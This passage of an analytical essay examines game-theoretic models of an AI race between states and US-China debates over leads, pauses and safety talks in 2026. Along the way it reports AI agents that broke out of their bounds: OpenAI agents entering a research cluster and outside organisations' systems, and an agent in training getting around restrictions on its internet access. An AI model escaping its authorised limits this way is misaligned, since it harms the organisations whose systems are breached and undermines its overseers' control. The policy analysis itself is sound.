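The net reading holds in only one of the four versions, the one with private harm and no loss from the rival's success. In that version, a state that builds the capability alone expects −0.5 while its rival expects 0, so the builder would have been better off second. In the other three versions, the sole builder still expects −0.5, but the state that stays out expects −0.7 or worse.

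### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

When harm is shared and neither state loses from the other's success, reducing the loss from a failure from 4 to 2 means that trust can no longer prevent a race. Racing alone is now worth 0.1, slightly more than staying out. If the rival races, racing is worth −0.25 and staying out is worth −0.6. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

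This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, even though both would be better off if they stayed silent. A state in this position would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so reassurance is useless and only a change in the payoffs, such as an enforceable penalty for racing, would help.

Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of an AI race, as does the forum post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. People who think a race is inevitable usually have that model in mind.

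Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that either description can be right. In their model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, so harm is shared. A country that develops at the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of coming first. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

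(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The gain is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If the shared harm is 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 3, each will keep to the normal pace as long as it trusts the other to do so.

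Restraint is also easier to sustain while AGI still seems far away. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which the countries invest round after round until one of them builds AGI, and earn something from lesser AI systems in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 2, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable when a country earns at least 0.05 more per round from normal development than from accelerating alone, perhaps because rushed products sell badly. If the chance is 80 per cent, the difference has to be more than 1.6.

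Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side ever accelerates. This threat works only if they can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also moves from simple race games to games in which risks accumulate, and finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

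*Against racing to AGI* starts from the prisoner's dilemma that it attributes to advocates of racing. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper then argues that advocates underestimate the catastrophic risks, and lowers each state's payoff in a mutual race from 2 to 1.

That change makes the race a worse outcome, but each state still does better by racing, whether the other races (1 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3). The game would become a trust dilemma only if the value of racing alone fell from 4 to less than 3. Some of the paper's other arguments support a lower value. For example, it gives reasons to doubt that a small lead would bring a decisive advantage, since a state might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its model or sabotage its work before it got there.

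The paper also objects to treating the rival's choice as fixed. It allows that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but calls such certainty implausible, partly because a state can influence its rival through deterrence and cooperation.

### How much care racers take

States can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice, which several later models extend. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 that takes every precaution (a safety level of 1) scores −0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.2 and has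 a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0 to 1. Every team gets 0 in a disaster, so harm is shared. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The next table gives the chance of disaster in some examples, calculated from their formulas. In the standard case, two teams have maximum enmity, and capability varies between the teams as much as safety can.

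| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability varies twice as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. The danger also falls when success with the technology depends more on skill than on haste, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

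Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, while a lead of 1 allows full precautions.

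In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the weaker one sometimes wins. It wins less often when a parameter called decisiveness is higher. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 20.

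They find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can then determine who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When luck matters a good deal, states that know each other's capabilities take more care than states that know only their own. In highly decisive races, openness can make states less careful, because two states that discover they are nearly equal in capability both reduce safety. In one of their examples, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy at a decisiveness of about 6.

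Sarah Kreps argues that a fairly open race would be safer than a secret one. She may be right if AI progress still depends heavily on luck, but if developers know that more computing power will reliably produce a better model, publishing how close they are could make them reckless. The short leads of 2026 make this a serious concern, though nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. They suggest that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the United States hurry because it publicly revealed a close race, whereas South Africa's secret nuclear programme prompted no such response from its rivals. These cases show that information can affect how fast states move, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because a government can speed up a satellite programme without accepting a greater risk of a disaster for everyone.

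In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state takes less care if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because its own precautions then protect it less. With maximum enmity, equal responsibility for safety and no knowledge of capabilities, precautions can fall by half. Care also falls if one government minds disasters less than the other. A cautious democracy would take fewer precautions when racing a less cautious autocracy than when racing another democracy.

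### The laggard that cuts corners

States can also learn during a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the draft paper that described the "break-in period", models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands well. If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. If one state wins safely, the other loses an amount between 0 and 1 that again represents enmity.

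Stafford and colleagues' main result is that the follower waits if it is far behind or not very hostile. If it is hostile and close enough to have a reasonable chance of winning, it deploys what it has, even though it understands the technology poorly. They compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but could win by taking a short cut.

If this follower catches up, the danger can fall, because the follower can then achieve the same performance more safely. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find near-ties dangerous when capabilities are public. The difference is that in their older model, extra capability does not make a technology better understood, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, more knowledge makes it safer as well as more powerful.

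They also find that safer technology can increase the total danger. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of it causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the follower waits to catch up before deploying. Above 20 per cent, neither uses its most powerful version until it has fully mastered the technology. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would deploy their most powerful version without waiting to master it.

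Sharing safety methods with rivals, as Rendall and colleagues recommend, could backfire in the same way if a partial improvement in safety led a state to deploy a system it had considered too dangerous. This risk is lowest between bitter enemies, who may deploy their most powerful systems anyway.

Stafford and colleagues also tried a version with private harm. They give the example of the more than 15,000 people who died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly adopted new aircraft. The same two patterns appeared. When harm is private, a state no longer needs to win quickly to prevent a reckless rival from causing a shared disaster, but it still loses something if the rival succeeds. This matches the two-state game, in which a loss from the rival's victory was enough to bring back the dilemma.

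### When pausing is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Their model has four main variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap, *Δ* | How far the leader is ahead of the follower |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 to 1 |
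| Cost of lost control, *C* | How bad a catastrophe is for both states, compared with a benefit of 1 from winning safely |
| Technological uncertainty, *σ* | How unsure states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and so how much luck matters |

In the model, a state can either race or pause to make its system as safe as possible. The pause is temporary, so a state that pauses can still win. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while one that paused never does. Between two equally capable states, with an uncertainty of 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

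Four situations, or "worlds", are possible. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

The next table gives the range of *C* for each world, calculated from their formulas for an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner-take-all race. Losing such a race is worth 0, so *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is for a state than simply losing.

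| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Two equal states race if the harm they would suffer from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm is nine times that value, each pauses even if the other races. Between those levels, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.

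With a large gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. At a catastrophe cost of 2, it prefers to pause and accept a lower chance of winning, while the follower races because it has little to lose. The leader then wins 62 per cent of the time, without causing a catastrophe. The follower wins the other 38 per cent and fails in 15 per cent of those cases, so the total risk is about 6 per cent. That is well below the 15 per cent risk when both states race, but all of it comes from the follower.

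A pause is easier when winning brings less advantage or when technological uncertainty is greater. If the winner takes all (an advantage of 1), two equal states always pause once the harm from a catastrophe would exceed 8.9. This threshold falls to 5.9 if the winner's advantage is 0.7. It falls to 2.2 if the winner still takes all and technological uncertainty doubles, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning.

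The figure of 15 per cent is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, though the surveys do not yield it directly. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In the model, the risk a state accepts also determines how much speed it gains. A less dangerous race would be harder to prevent, because with a risk of 5 per cent, two equal states would race as long as the harm from a catastrophe was less than 2.9, compared with 1.6 in the original example.

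Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite public letters, the creation of government safety institutes and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence indicates concern, but it does not show that any government puts the cost above the threshold for a pause. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

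They present a catastrophe cost greater than the value of winning as an advance on Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that model can express much the same preference through low enmity, since only the relative sizes of the losses matter. In a winner-takes-all race, a catastrophe cost of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.38, and a cost of 8.9 to about 0.1. The name "enmity" is therefore slightly misleading, because two bitter rivals could have a low value if they fear a disaster far more than they fear each other.

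### The models compared

| Model | What each state chooses | Who suffers from a failure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up for speed | Everyone equally | Enmity and knowledge of capabilities increase the danger; more teams usually do |
| Stafford and colleagues | When to deploy, and how powerful a version | Both states; in one version, mainly the state that deploys | A hostile follower that is fairly close cuts corners |
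| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much safety to give up for speed | Everyone equally | Openness helps unless small leads decide the race |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Whether to race | Both states, if they race | Racing is a mistake if a state can influence its rival |
| Abraham and colleagues | Normal or accelerated development | Both states equally | The dilemma depends on whether the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost |
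| Roussel and colleagues | Whether to race or pause | Both states equally | A pause is rational if a catastrophe would be costly enough |

Nearly all of these models assume that the first developer does not bear the largest share of the harm, so they cannot test whether it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify assuming equal harm by noting that a nuclear test that set fire to the atmosphere would have been equally bad for every state. The assumption suits an uncontrolled superintelligence much better than a laboratory leak or a broken power grid.

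Equal harm also leaves little room for the net reading, because the winner then does at least as well as the state it beats.

In these models, people can agree about the danger and still disagree about racing. In the two-state game, two governments could both put the chance of failure at 30 per cent and the resulting harm at 4. One might stay out because it thinks the harm would be private, while the other races because it thinks the harm would be shared.

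### What the models leave out

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, but these models treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go. Racing may be worthwhile for a company even when it is not for its country, because the company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company receives the whole gain of 1 from success. If it fails, it loses 1 and goes bankrupt, and the rest of its country loses another 3. With a 70% chance of success, the expected value of winning is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 1) = 0.4 for the company and −0.5 for its country. This company would therefore still race even if the harm were entirely private, meaning confined to its own country.

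Governments have internal conflicts too. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party facing an election may prefer a quick success to a policy that is better for the country in the long run.

A state needs much more confidence in each rival to stay out of the race when it has several rivals. In the two-state game with shared harm and no loss from a rival's success, a state stays out if it thinks there is at least a 41 per cent chance that the other will too. With ten equal states deciding independently, it would have to be about 90 per cent sure that each of the other nine will stay out, because a single racer could cause a disaster for all.

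Adding rivals can sometimes make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. In a race among three states, Stafford and colleagues find that two leaders and one follower can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader with two followers. A government that focused only on its closest rival could miss these effects.

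Real failures may do less harm abroad than at home. In the two-state game, suppose a failure causes a loss of 4 for the responsible state and some fraction of that for the other state. If a state loses nothing when its rival succeeds, joining a racing rival becomes worthwhile once the fraction exceeds 42 per cent. Partly shared harm can therefore create a trust dilemma. A state that wants to discourage racing has a reason to contain the effects of its rivals' accidents, for example by securing its own networks, because containment makes it safer to stay out of the race.

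A failure can also be too small to end the race. Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents might cause a public backlash and slow the country that hurried. The training pauses at American companies in 2026 show how this could happen. The leader would then lose some of its advantage by hurrying, whereas in most of the models haste is an advantage until a disaster occurs. Most of the models also end when somebody wins, so they leave out any system that the loser builds later.

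Leaders may also be wrong about their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Americans quickly built up their own. By 1961, when they discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would not succeed in building one.

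In the shared-harm game, one government's mistake about the risk can start a race. Suppose the true chance of failure is 30 per cent, but one government believes it is 10 per cent. It thinks racing alone is worth (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 4) = 0.5, so it races whatever its rival does. The other government knows the true risk and would prefer that nobody raced. But it can't avoid the harm by staying out, so it races as well. If the harm were private and the other government lost nothing when its rival succeeded, it could stay out, and a failure would harm only the optimistic government.

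## How governments and laboratories treat a lead

How a government uses a lead depends on what it thinks the dangers are. If it mainly fears its rival's AI, it will want to keep the whole lead. If it mainly fears losing control of AI, it may give up part of the lead to make its systems safer. And if it thinks its own citizens are likely victims, it has a reason to be careful whatever its rival does.

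### Keeping the lead for protection

Trump wants to keep the lead. Global Times reports that on 13 September he said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted it to stay that way. He was willing to put some guardrails in place, but he compared people who warn about AI to "very negative forces" and said the things they feared would not happen. Before meeting Xi later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

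In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

This reasoning assumes that the main threat is foreign and that American systems are unlikely to cause a disaster. The incidents of 2026 count against the second assumption. OpenAI's agents got into the company's own research cluster, and a longer lead over China would not have prevented that.

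Anthropic argues for an American lead without denying that AI is dangerous. Its case in *2028* starts with an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. If the United States also stops Chinese laboratories from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

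Anthropic expects an American lead over China to make AI safer. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

Race models partly support the case for a larger lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But hostility between teams makes all of them less careful. Anthropic wants to widen the lead by denying chips to Chinese companies, which is unlikely to make China less hostile, so hostility could cancel some of the safety benefit.

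In Anthropic's gloomier scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese hackers have got further into American infrastructure, and democracies have no security advantage despite having built the technology first. This implies that being first brings little protection unless the lead lasts. If Anthropic is right, the benefit of being first may be fairly small at the moment.

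Nobody seems to know how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the China researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a longer lead how far ahead was far enough. None had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that their implicit answer was the larger the better.

She thinks the worry has more to do with psychology than with measurements. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones over the past year, yet people keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win. They point to its electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and extra power is of little use without advanced chips. They also point to talent, but of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions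 in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

If Qian is right, lengthening the lead from six months to two years might not make American officials more willing to slow down. They could show otherwise by saying in advance how long a lead would be enough and what they would do once they had it.

### Spending the lead on safety

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about AI safety. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does. Since China won't, America can't either.

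In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that the United States could slow down by as much as its lead over Chinese projects, but that they would pull ahead if it slowed down by more. He therefore wanted to make the lead as large as possible before slowing down. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report that he called for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

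On this view, a lead gives a state limited time to slow down before its rivals catch up. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its laboratories halve their pace while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and lasts a year.

But Chinese laboratories might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and learn from published research. By the article's estimate, they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely.

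If the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy. If Chinese laboratories in the example lost a third of their pace as a result, the lead would shrink by only a sixth of a month each month and last three years instead of one. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much less time the United States has if Chinese laboratories can keep up their pace alone.

ChinaTalk considers two ways for American laboratories to slow down. Limiting the computing power they use, or how far they automate their research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Having them test finished models for longer before releasing them might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait too.

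Holding models back does not make the laboratories safer, however. Most of the accidents in 2026 happened while companies were training or testing their agents. A company that keeps a new model in-house for an extra six months reduces the risk to its customers and gives imitators less to copy, but its own networks and anything its agents can reach remain exposed. During those months, a larger share of the danger would come from the leading state's laboratories.

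A company's lead is also shorter than its country's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it could be six months ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still have no significant lead. The United States can use its lead only if the leading companies slow down together, as Amodei proposes, or the government makes them.

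The US government shows little sign of pausing AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

### The pauses of July to September

American companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

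OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

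These pauses show that companies will give up some time for safety. But the August pause was only about a twelfth as long as a six-month lead, and it covered only part of OpenAI's training. The September pause was broader and had no fixed end, so it could have taken much more time.

The pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes companies careful. OpenAI and Anthropic acted when they learned that their agents had broken into real systems, and the gap with China had not suddenly widened. OpenAI had been just as far ahead in late May, when one of its teams saw some of the agents' behaviour and the company carried on. The accidents prompted the pauses, though a lead may have made pausing easier.

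They also happened without any concession from China. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times in September that "No company will actually slow down", because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. OpenAI had already slowed down briefly in August, seemingly mostly because of problems of its own. It had lost exclusive control of a research cluster and had to explain to other organisations how its agents had got into their systems.

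### Caution whatever the rival does

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks governments can act in the same way. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country would keep competing but would also reduce the risks of its own systems, because it considers this essential to its own security. He thinks binding agreements between the two are probably not possible for now.

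The countries would still talk to each other, and could exchange methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens or evade human control. Some of these methods might also help the other side build those capabilities, so Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that add much more to safety than to capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it.

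He thinks officials can lie about their intentions more easily than they can fake an understanding of a technical problem over several days of detailed discussion, so he does not rely on trust. American officials could use such talks to learn whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. Without them, each side would probably assume that the other was ignoring safety.

Sheehan's argument gives both countries a reason to be careful. He does not claim that the leader is in more danger than the follower, so his argument supports neither the share reading nor the net reading. Someone who accepts the share reading would add that the first developer has more reason to be careful, because more of the accidents would happen on its territory.

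However, self-interest may not produce enough caution when harm is shared. Suppose a failure would do 100 units of damage to each of two states, and a safety measure would reduce the chance of that failure by 2 percentage points. The measure is worth 2 units to each state. If it costs 3, neither state has a reason to adopt it alone, although it would save the two states 4 in total. Parallel safety therefore works best for accidents that mainly hurt the country responsible, such as a damaged power grid, and less well for an uncontrolled superintelligence. Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient.

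In a 2025 essay, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri attacks the belief that a country becomes safer by removing rules that slow its AI companies down. In his view, removing them would not bring the promised lasting lead, faster innovation or better national security. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and asks why anyone would give up lasting protection for such a brief advantage. He argues that if each country removes its safeguards because it fears the other, both become less safe.

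A small gap in test scores can represent several months of work, and a few months may be enough to repair a lot of software. Abiri's point about lasting protection is stronger. A country that abolishes its safety rules to gain a six-month lead may still lack them after the lead is gone.

Like Sheehan, he expects the danger to reach everyone. This gives the leader a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show that the leader would have been better off in second place. In November 2026, he suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

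### What China says about the American lead

Chinese leaders accept that AI is dangerous but reject American plans for dealing with it. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

He had used similar words in Washington in September. That month China published the third version of its AI safety framework. The Greek news site Enikos, citing the Guardian, reports that the framework covers autonomous agents, cyber threats and the possibility of a system learning to improve itself.

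The Foreign Ministry was much less friendly towards Amodei's essay. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" for AI.

The newspaper is state-run, but its warning that a "winner" cannot escape the risks is not a formal statement of government policy.

Chinese commentators often treat calls for a slowdown as a way to protect American dominance. Ma argued in Global Times that anyone whose lead is under threat would like the others to slow down. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the paper that safety rules should not be used to lock in existing advantages. Amodei had given them reason for suspicion by proposing to slow American companies only as far as their lead allowed, while also holding Chinese companies back.

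Critics may be right that an American company wants to keep its Chinese competitors behind, but they can still be wrong about the danger. The company may also be afraid of what it is building.

Sheehan and Zhuang think many observers misread the official Chinese reaction. The Foreign Ministry and state newspapers concentrated on Amodei's remarks about the Communist Party and said little about slowing down itself. Outside government, much of the Chinese technology and policy community seemed sceptical of the idea rather than opposed to it. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In private, a few influential people were interested in slowing down as one response to the risks.

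This only slightly weakens the claim that China will never slow down. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that Chinese companies have less computing power and think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about fake videos of political leaders, people becoming dependent on chatbots, and social unrest. A company that expects no crisis soon has little reason to slow down, especially if it is trying to catch up.

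China could benefit from being second if the risks appeared in the United States first. Zilan Qian came close to saying this when she told Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts. Xi and Guo did not argue this in the statements quoted here. They spoke of risks that countries should manage together, which fits poorly with the idea that China could safely watch from a distance.

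Watching would also show China only what American companies disclosed. OpenAI took months to tell even Australia, a US ally, about the breach of that country's Medicare portal.

A slowdown in the United States might not let China catch up. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* argues that American politicians who restrained their own companies would also try to restrain Chinese ones, so that nobody could accuse them of helping China win. China cannot make enough advanced chips to meet its own needs, so tighter export controls could slow its companies for years.

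### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first exchange in the United States in September. The two governments then agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" in its statements, even when it means existing systems.

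Neither the United States nor China agreed to slow down. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The US lead in AI may have made safety talks with China easier. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve them. That fits Anthropic's view that cooperation is easier from a position of strength. But the lead has not brought an agreement to limit anything, and Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

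Bessent said the two presidents had agreed at the November summit in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

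The two governments left the details to their officials, who were due to hold the next round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent had said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

The incident channel also needs rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in a post that the two sides had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also wanted them to decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it does not. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn republished the post.

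Such a channel could be particularly valuable to the state in the lead. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. In the 2026 cases, every stray agent whose developer is known was American. If one entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials who had read about Mythos might well take it for an American attack. The United States would then face retaliation for an accident, and the channel might help it explain in time. But American officials would first have to know what had happened, and in 2026 OpenAI sometimes took months to find out what its own agents had done.
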